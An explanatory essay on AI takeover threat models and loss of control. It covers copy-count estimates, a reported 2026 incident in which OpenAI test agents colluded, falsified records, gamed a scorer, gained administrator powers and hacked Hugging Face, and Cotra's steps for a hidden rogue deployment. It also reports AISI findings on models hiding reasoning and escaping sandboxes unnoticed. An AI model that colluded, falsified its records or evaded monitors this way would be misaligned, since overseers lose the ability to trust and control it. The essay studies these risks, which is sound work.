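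METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also tried to measure the speed of progress directly. It examined about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. Other people can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

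METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models and eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This speed-up is the gain from one model to a later one, on a single task with a clear score.

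Making researchers faster does not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power, which does not grow just because researchers work faster. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress this way would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It offers a guess that the pace would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and that a forty-fold increase would far more than double it. If that guess is right, a feedback loop strong enough to matter is much closer than Anthropic's estimate implies.

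This uncertainty already affects safety decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. A company that doubles its pace in a year is far slower than the weekly doublings in the example above, but a loop that later runs very fast could look the same at the start.

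### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that people could lose to AI without any intelligence explosion. He sets aside why AI systems would turn against people and considers whether they could win if they did. He imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more. Its strength would come from the number of copies that could be run, because training an AI costs far more than running it, much as Microsoft spent far more to develop Windows than anyone spends to run it.

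Karnofsky estimates how many copies a developer could run for a year with the same amount of computing that it took to train the system. The sum divides the operations used in training by the operations one copy needs in a year:

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸.

Here 10³⁰ is the number of operations used in training, 10¹⁴ is the number per second needed to run one copy, and 3.15 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. The result is about 320 million copies. Karnofsky points out that this is over a thousand times the staff of Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Copies also work nights and weekends, while a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. At an ordinary human pace, the copies would therefore do the work of about 1.4 billion people.

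He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing advanced AI would need. His figure for the computing needed to run the AI is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his figure for training it is ten times what she expected developers to be able to afford in 2036. Both choices make the answer larger. With her central figures, it falls to 3.2 million.

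But Karnofsky chose figures for a world in which human-level AI arrives fairly early, around 2036. In Cotra's framework, an even earlier arrival would mean a smaller training run, and so fewer copies that the developer could run at first. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years therefore cannot rely on the figure of 320 million.

Figures for 2026 show how much this matters. Anthropic has not published the training compute of its leading models, but *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, speculatively estimates it at about 10²⁷ operations. The compute needed to run a model is also a guess. By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number it uses at each step) for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A model with a trillion active parameters that writes 50 tokens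 a second would need 2 × 10¹² × 50 = 10¹⁴ operations per second, which matches Karnofsky's figure. A model a tenth of that size would need 10¹³.

| Inputs | Operations in training | Operations per second for one copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| Cotra's central figures for 2036 | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |
| 2026, large model | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 320,000 |
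| 2026, smaller model | 10²⁷ | 10¹³ | 3.2 million |

If each copy takes as much computing power to run as Karnofsky assumed, the estimate for 2026 is 320,000 copies, a thousand times fewer than his. That is about the workforce of one very large company. It could do a great deal of research or hacking, but it would not rival humanity in numbers. The copies would also be of a 2026 model, which does not yet match people at everything they do on a computer.

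Counting copies "for a year" may understate how many could run at once. If the training run lasted three months, the machines that did it could run about 1.3 million copies at once for as long as they were kept on. Developers can use other machines too. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money that pays for more hardware, and to find ways to use hardware more efficiently. If a copy cost a dollar an hour to run and earned twenty, the supply of chips and electricity would limit the number of copies much more than money would. Going from 320,000 copies to 320 million takes about ten doublings.

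Even a huge population of AI systems would start out on servers that people control. If the systems' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the places that hold most of the machines. Karnofsky therefore thinks the systems would need an "AI headquarters", a site where they could safely run servers and factories. They might get one through human allies, recruited with threats, lies or sincere promises of good treatment once the AI is in charge. The allies would rent the servers and buy the land in their own names, so the authorities would see an ordinary business. Meanwhile, the other copies of the AI would mostly behave well, since this would lead people to build more of them.

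Keeping the number of AI systems small would not remove the danger. If people ran human-level AI on only a tiny part of the world's computers, one system that broke into enough servers to copy itself could recruit a few people, make money and multiply in the unused capacity, with little competition from other AI. Karnofsky, borrowing an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, compares this situation to dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks.

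### A few decisive skills

Both accounts assume AI with very broad abilities, which a takeover may not require. Sotala points out that superintelligence matters to the argument only because it would include the skills a takeover needs. A system with only those skills would be just as dangerous. He calls these skills *crucial capabilities* and focuses on three that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

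This is his answer to critics who say that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions. An AI would not have to surpass people in all of them. A system that was bad at writing novels and at physics could still be a better hacker than any of the people defending against it.

How capable an AI system must be depends on the defences it faces. A system that could shut down a badly protected power grid might achieve nothing against a well-protected one, so the danger can grow or shrink even if the AI stays the same. Sometimes no unusual ability is needed. Sotala observes that anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence.

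But the person who started that war would not rule what was left, and this difference between destruction and control affects much of the argument. Sotala introduces the term *major strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious harm worldwide and at least ten million deaths. Superiority in hacking or biological weapons might well be enough to cause such a catastrophe. To dominate humanity, the AI, or people working for it, would also have to keep power stations and chip factories running, hold off rivals and prevent a recovery, perhaps for generations.

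Manipulation is the skill that comes closest to being enough on its own for an AI to dominate humanity. An AI that could persuade enough of the right people would not need to be good at engineering or war, because its followers would have those skills. Hacking and the ability to make biological weapons seem more useful as parts of a longer path. Hacking could provide money and hidden servers, and the threat of a biological weapon could make governments hesitate to attack.

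A system might also act well before it could dominate humanity, as in Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario. It might do so only to gain enough independence to survive a takeover by a more powerful AI. The resulting disorder could make it harder for countries to coordinate to prevent another AI project from going out of control.

### Would the copies act together?

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AI systems coordinate against people. If they do not, their numbers give them much less of an advantage. Readers of his essay objected that even a small difference in goals might break up an alliance between powerful systems. They also asked why AI systems that companies developed separately, for different purposes, would not have goals as varied as people's.

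Copies of a single model seem the most likely to cooperate, but the same design does not guarantee the same goal. Two copies could represent opposite sides in a lawsuit, for example. If each copy's main goal were to keep itself running, the copies would compete for the same chips. Their interests would coincide if they all aimed for the same result in the world, such as more proved theorems, regardless of who achieved it.

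Large conspiracies are also hard to keep secret. Suppose a plot involves 10,000 systems and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it. The chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Human plotters face something like this problem, but copies of one model may not, because their choices are far from independent. If they all have the same evidence, they may all report the plot or all stay silent. The outcome then depends largely on that model's dispositions, and a developer who got them right would have thousands of potential informers.

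Karnofsky replied that he sees no clear answer. He thought it reasonably likely that AI systems would share many goals, and reasonably likely that they would coordinate more easily with one another than with people, provided that developers made them all in very similar ways. Researchers can observe how agents behave when they have the chance to help one another, and such observations should count for more than arguments from shared design.

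Karnofsky also doesn't expect a balance of power between companies and governments to protect people. A balance works if each side's AI stays loyal to that side. If the systems were willing to join forces with each other, he argues, the important comparison would be between the resources of all AI systems and those of all people.

Disagreement among the systems would not necessarily save humanity either. One reader compared it to wars between people, which may benefit some animals but leave humans in control. The reader saw more hope in fierce competition early on, since it might give people time to react before one system defeated the rest.

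Time to react would help only if people used it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and people still go quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win. A reader answered that revolutions divide people, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, giving people a strong reason to unite against it. The reader admitted that humanity's record of uniting against global problems is far from perfect.

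### Why intelligence might not bring power

Grace doubts that being cleverer than people would be enough to overpower them. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary present-day American. Fetching water could take Alice the whole day, whereas Bob can buy drinks from other continents. Bob's advantage comes from the knowledge that earlier generations built up and shared, and from the banks, markets and communications that let huge numbers of people work together.

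If so, a system somewhat cleverer than any individual would still be far weaker than a society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the twentieth century.

Within a society, intelligence also brings less power than one might expect. Grace cites a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far too small an advantage to let them take over the world. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty bring power too, and AI systems might have little of any of them. If owners keep whatever their systems earn, the systems will not get rich by working. Owners who cannot tell what a system's goals are have a reason to give the job to a person using less autonomous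 software, even if the system would do it slightly better.

Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody, however clever, can win at noughts and crosses against a competent opponent, and AI probably cannot predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. In contests such as lawsuits, being better than the other side always helps, but the other side can use AI too. Grace thinks AI agents should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. An AI artist would work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using an image generator in late 2022.

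These objections are strong when applied to a lone system slightly above human level, but Grace accepts that they weaken as AI systems become more capable or more numerous. She thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's recorded knowledge and at coordinating. In fields where progress depends on a few exceptional people, the first AI to surpass the best of them would also surpass everyone else put together. She considers the combined capability of AI systems decisive. Systems that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

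Karnofsky's argument depends on the number of AIs, and Grace's account of where power comes from supports it in one respect, because hundreds of millions of copies that shared their discoveries would have what Alice lacked. MIRI's superintelligence also meets the objection, because MIRI's minimum case is a nation of scientists, which is already a society. But if human-level thought takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, the hardware that could run 320,000 copies at human speed could run only about thirty minds at 10,000 times that speed. MIRI's nation would need either vastly more hardware than a 2026 training run or ways of thinking that take much less computation, which a self-improving AI might find.

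One superintelligence and a very large population of ordinary systems could do about the same total amount of mental work. They differ mainly in unity. Unlike a single system, a population would have to persuade its members to cooperate, and people could try to divide it.

Grace adds that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would apply equally to corporations. They pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond the ability of any individual, and people have so far kept the resulting problems manageable. She suggests this may be because corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. An employee can refuse an order, leak a memo or resign. A corporation that replaced its employees with copies of one model would lose that protection.

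## Could AI agents take control from inside the company that built them?

AI developers may be the first corporations to hand most of their work to copies of one model. They already use agents to write code, run experiments and help build the next models, and their data centres hold the computing power that a growing number of agents would need. Agents that turned against their developer would therefore have little reason to escape and look for servers elsewhere.

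### Training on approval

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, gives a reason to expect such agents. She thought that within 15 to 30 years developers could plausibly build AI that would transform science and technology, and the essay starts from the simplest way she could imagine them doing so. They would train one powerful neural network on many hard tasks at once, such as programming, writing novels and forecasting, and reward it for results that people approved of.

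People training a model can only reward what looks good to them. Suppose a model has to write a program, and a reviewer checks it with ten tests. A program that works will pass, but so will one that recognises the ten tests and prints the expected answers. If the fake is easier to write, training will tend to favour it. If the reviewer catches the fake and marks it down, the model may learn to stop cheating, or only to cheat in ways the reviewer won't catch, and the scores look the same either way. A model that understood its graders would do best by being honest only where they could check.

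Cotra argued that such a system could later seize control even if it didn't dislike anyone. Once it did much of the world's work, taking over the grading could bring it a higher score than honest work would, and people would be an obstacle because they could take that score away.

The argument has a gap, because a system that learns through rewards doesn't necessarily care about them. It might value good work, or just pick up habits. Cotra's conclusion also applies only to developers who take no specific countermeasures, as her title makes clear. Until recently, most of the evidence came from small cases, in which a single agent edited the file containing its tests so that they would pass.

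### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI ran a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to message each other. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

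In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research reconstructed what happened. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted in less than a week, and read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

The trouble began because some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which they had not intended. Many agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. But because they had read the paper describing the test, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer.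 They spent the following days trying to get around that check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so they could simply have submitted their answers.

The agents organised this work on a large scale. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents tried to learn how the scorer worked, while others tried to replace the impossible tasks with easier ones or falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain falsified actions. The falsifications the investigators found were all small tests, though they could not rule out subtler cases.

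The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to understand the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working login details exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

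The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One decided to continue anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. Three to six agents considered alerting people, but none did.

This is some of the first direct evidence on whether copies of a model would act together against people's wishes, a question Karnofsky left open. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none did would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. So either each agent's chance was far below 1 per cent or their choices were closely linked. But the silence had partly ordinary causes, since some agents noted that they had no user to tell and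 others treated reporting as outside their task.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that other agents could learn from the results. This is weaker evidence of loyalty than it may seem, because many of them had already seen the answer to their task and expected the scorer to fail them for it, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment also abandoned its own version when it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit.

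### The limits of the inquiry

OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. This left out a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, as well as earlier training runs. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI staff had seen an agent use a message board in May. The investigators' remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done greater harm in other circumstances.

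The investigators spent six days at OpenAI but could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI has since deactivated it and withdrawn its own researchers' access.

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining agents, to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. One agent had disguised a harmful change to Hugging Face's software as a routine one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they could not be sure they would have noticed if it had.

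OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader objected that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent, because the investigators need OpenAI's goodwill to get access to future incidents. That would give them a reason to play down what they found. Cotra may have been biased in the other direction, since she had been warning about agents like these for four years. Either bias would affect the central facts little, because the messages survive and Hugging Face detected the attack itself.

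### From a hidden foothold to control

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra describes how a group of agents like this could go on to take over its developer, and eventually much more. She begins with a *rogue deployment*, in which AI agents run on an organisation's computers for purposes and under conditions its staff have not approved. Agents that obtained an employee's powers could start new agents, instruct them and switch off the monitoring. Their purpose might be as minor as finding better ways to cheat on tests.

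The July agents did not get this far. OpenAI's staff had launched them, each with a task and a limited budget, and the need to save that budget shaped much of what they did. Hidden agents without such limits could work on a project for months. Cotra imagines between 100 and 10,000 of them. By the previous section's rough estimate, the hardware behind a 2026 training run might run about 320,000 copies of a large model, so 1,000 hidden agents would use about 0.3 per cent of it.

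The agents would then have to stay hidden while the company trained new models every few weeks. They could send each new model instructions for joining them, or tamper with its training data to make it favour them. They could also mislead the AI systems the company used to investigate suspicious events. Cotra points out that staff might not recognise this as sabotage, because agents already make many careless mistakes.

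Meanwhile, competition would push the company to hand more of its research and operations to AI. The rogue agents would gain from this without seizing anything, because people would be giving the work to models the agents already influenced. By then, governments and armed forces might also depend on the company's systems, which could give the agents a way to gain military power.

| Step | Evidence so far |
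|---|---|
| Agents break their developer's limits and work together | Observed in July 2026 |
| They gain administrator powers over some of the developer's computers | Observed in July 2026 |
| They launch further agents that staff do not know about, and keep them hidden | Conjecture |
| They recruit later models or corrupt their training | Conjecture, with a partial precedent |
| They gain control of the company and of its future models | Conjecture, though companies do hand more and more work to AI |
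| They gain power over states that depend on those models | Conjecture |

Agents gained administrator powers more than once. On 26 June they gained control of this kind over the internal system that supplies agents with software. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, replaced the system and wiped the messages stored there. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. On 19 July agents gained administrator powers over the group of computers they were running on, so conspicuously that OpenAI's security staff noticed and quickly shut them down.

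The partial precedent also dates from 19 July. According to Cotra's account of OpenAI's report, those agents ran on a different model from the earlier ones. They found the old messages, continued the earlier agents' work and completed a project that their predecessors had failed to finish. Nobody had recruited the later agents, but they used what agents on another model had learned.

Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment within about six months of the incident, unless companies greatly improve their security. This forecast is only about ability. Agents might not try, and any step in the chain could fail. Computing power is expensive, so companies have a reason to track who uses it. They could also keep records that agents cannot alter and require a person to approve every large launch. The more steps agents need, the more chances staff have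 to notice something wrong, especially if progress is slow enough for them to investigate.

Monitors built on a different model might also help, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggested that models with openly available weights could do this job. Cotra was doubtful, because she expects them to be much less capable than the models they would have to watch.

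### A score or an agenda?

A less alarming explanation of the July incident is that the agents were only trying to get a good test score. The test required them to hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, had not sealed off the test properly, and had included many tasks that the agents could pass only by cheating. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) similarly took the incident as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people give them.

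Much of what the investigators found fits this explanation. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to falsify their records, they said it was to fool the automatic scorer. They considered how to avoid detection by people only rarely and weakly. Agents preparing a long campaign against their developer would presumably have been more careful to avoid notice.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before the investigators' report appeared, lists several of these mitigating factors but argues that they miss the point, because misalignment was always likely to involve a system doing what someone told it to do by means that nobody wanted. The article also cites the writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in July, and a truly rogue one that has left its servers and is working to evade human control.

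A desire for a high score explains the events of July better than a hidden agenda does, but it doesn't rule out Cotra's chain. In the classifier's sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login details, often without a clear idea of how these would help. This is a simple form of power-seeking, and it came from an ordinary goal. Agents that cared only about their scores would have a reason to set up a rogue deployment if secret helpers would raise those scores.

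It is less clear how long such agents would keep going. An agent whose goal ends when it submits its answer has little reason to spend months taking over a company. Cotra replies that the time spans are growing. Earlier cases of cheating typically lasted minutes, whereas the July projects lasted days and outlasted many of the agents that worked on them. She also suggests that a rogue deployment's purpose could change over time, because the groups that last will be those that work to keep themselves going.

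Experiments could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could tell agents partway through a task that they had already passed. Agents that wanted only the score should then stop, while agents that wanted access or influence for other reasons would keep gathering it. Researchers could also offer a choice between a higher score and continued access to a system after the task ended. Testing whether agents hide from human reviewers would be less informative, since an agent might do that just to protect its score. Cotra thinks the July agents might well have hidden from reviewers if they had read that people, not a program, would check their work.

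Repeating the July test with different tasks would help show what triggered the behaviour. OpenAI has described an agent that also broke out of its test environment and cheated on a biology task that was impossible because a necessary tool was missing. This suggests that the impossibility of the July tasks mattered more than their connection with hacking. But nobody can repeat the test on the main model while it remains inaccessible.

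Training records would also be informative. According to Cotra's summary, OpenAI's report indicates that training taught the agents to collaborate and, in some runs, rewarded attempts to break out of their test environments. Training also seems to have rewarded the use of improvised message boards. If training directly rewarded most of the July behaviour, developers may be able to remove it by changing the rewards. But habits learned in training cannot explain the whole plan, since no agent had attacked Hugging Face there. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for inquiries into the motives behind such incidents and how training produces them, but the terms of the July inquiry excluded training.

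### What controlled studies have found

Laboratory studies can vary one condition at a time, but they have not settled the question of motive either. Uuk and colleagues also gave a verdict on each of the eight properties in their October 2026 review of 19 studies. Three of the reviewers separately rated whether each study measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in the real world.

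They found the most evidence for strategic deception, with seven assessments, and judged it "weakly plausible", the same grade as for loss of control overall. Models had deceived people in several independent experiments, but it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or following patterns that artificial instructions had prompted. They gave the same grade to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The two studies of it found that models could go from simple cheating to tampering with the reward itself, but rarely did. They also judged agency, persuasion, self-preservation and learning wrong goals from good rewards "weakly plausible", on narrower evidence.

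The reviewers rated the other two properties lower. They called autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running, "speculative" because the two studies of it had conflicting results. They judged situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". The most rigorous study they reviewed found evidence against it, and the studies that found evidence for it could not rule out that models were only repeating memorised facts.

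The July agents were about a year newer than the newest models in the review, and some of their conduct strongly suggests that they understood their circumstances. They knew they were in a test, studied how it would be scored and planned around their remaining budgets.

The July incident also provides evidence that the studies lacked, because the agents broke into a real company. Uuk and colleagues note that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. But the incident was not a controlled experiment, so it is harder to tell what caused the agents' behaviour. The review assessed each property separately and did not estimate how dangerous several would be together. In July, cheating, deception and large-scale cooperation occurred together, and each made the others more effective.

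### Is oversight getting weaker?

Cotra's chain depends on people failing to notice what the agents are doing. In July, OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face while it was happening, even though the agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). More thorough monitoring of the same text might have stopped them, but such monitoring will work less well if models stop revealing so much.

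In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned that this could happen. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and examined five sources of information about AI systems, including their behaviour, written reasoning and the activity inside their networks. Taylor's personal view at the time was that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, but that this might become much harder as the systems grew more capable.

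By December, AISI had evidence that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some were weakening faster than its researchers had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

One of these properties is the need to write down difficult reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网科技, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot detect a plan that the model never writes down, although 40 minutes of mathematics is far less thinking than the July projects required.

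Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The tests measured only what models can do when instructed, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, the restricted environments in which developers confine agents. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32 per cent.

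The 45 per cent figure excludes refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its test runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped the weakest one unnoticed in about 16 per cent of the runs there (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

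## Could humanity lose control without any AI trying to take it?

In *gradual disempowerment*, people end up with little influence over their own societies without anyone plotting to take it from them. Companies use AI because it costs less than staff, officials use it because it clears the backlog, and people confide in it because it is patient. Monitoring catches AI systems that do something their overseers would object to, and here there may be none. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) introduced the concept, which had reached mainstream news by October 2026. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

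Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, and partly because these systems need people in order to function. A bakery owner who cares nothing for her customers still has to sell bread they like and pay her bakers enough that they turn up. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In a later essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit concludes that once human thinking stops being useful to these systems, we should expect them to serve people less well.

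### The economy, culture and the state

Workers in the United States have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that income. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make what people want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks the machines could not do. AI might compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

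Several pressures push companies to replace people with AI. A company whose managers approve every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide. Employers must also observe minimum wages and safety rules for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI. The expectation of automation can also reduce the supply of skilled people. A student who thinks AI will soon translate better than she ever could will not train as a translator, so there are fewer good human translators even before AI has caught up with them.

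Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people direct a shrinking share of the economy, though they may be richer than ever. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A family whose income has doubled is worse off if its rent and electricity cost five times as much.

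Culture has so far depended on people too. Recipes, religions and political ideas spread when people adopt them and pass them on. Some spread because they help their followers and others because they exploit a weakness, but an ideology that ruins its followers eventually has too few left to spread it. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

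The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, and much of its spread was due to people who found it entertaining. But it survived partly because machines reproduce it easily, which was true of no earlier cultural fashion.

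States need their citizens' taxes, labour and, in wartime, willingness to fight. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated police would remove that check, even if no ruler intended it. Citizens could also come to need AI to tell them what the law meant, if AI drafted and interpreted enough of it.

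### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a country has a national income of $500 billion a year. Workers earn $300 billion of it, and the owners of businesses and property receive the rest. A 30 per cent tax on all income raises $150 billion. Closing a quarter of the colleges would save $6 billion a year but eventually lower wages by a tenth, which would cost the treasury $9 billion a year in tax. Even a minister with no interest in education would therefore keep the colleges open.

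Now suppose AI doubles national income but does almost all the work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $300 billion | $50 billion |
| Profits | $200 billion | $950 billion |
| Tax revenue at 30% | $150 billion | $300 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Yearly effect of the closures on the budget | $3 billion loss | $4.5 billion gain |

The state is twice as rich and could easily afford its colleges, but it no longer has a financial reason to keep them. Strikes also put less financial pressure on the state. A month-long general strike that stopped the whole economy would once have cost the treasury $12.5 billion, a twelfth of its revenue. If AI systems keep running, the same strike costs $1.25 billion, less than 0.5% of revenue.

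The government might pay every citizen $15,000 a year. That would cost $150 billion and leave as much for everything else as the state had before. The payments would keep people out of poverty, but they would also reverse the old relationship by making citizens depend on the treasury. If a handful of AI companies paid most of the tax, ministers would have more reason to fear losing those companies than angering the public.

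Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Their governments can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal, and people who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. The comparison doesn't show that democracy would end, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still staff Norway's companies, ministries and army, so oil removed only part of the state's need for them. In the imagined country, AI could remove nearly all of that need, and citizens would have to rely on elections alone to keep the government serving their interests.

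### How one loss speeds the others

Damage to one of the three systems can spread to the others. The state might regulate the economy, and public opinion might restrain the state, but companies can use their money to influence both. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. A company that has grown rich by replacing its staff with AI can lobby against rules that require human staff, and pay for advertising that makes such rules seem old-fashioned. If the rules are loosened, the company can automate further and earn more money to spend on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

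Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. The $15,000 payment makes up for the economic loss, but it gives the state more power over its citizens. If the state restricts AI-made propaganda to protect culture, officials gain a say in what people may read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help only if AI had not already distorted what they believed. Each of these remedies has some use, but each depends on another system that is under pressure at the same time.

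### Two earlier versions

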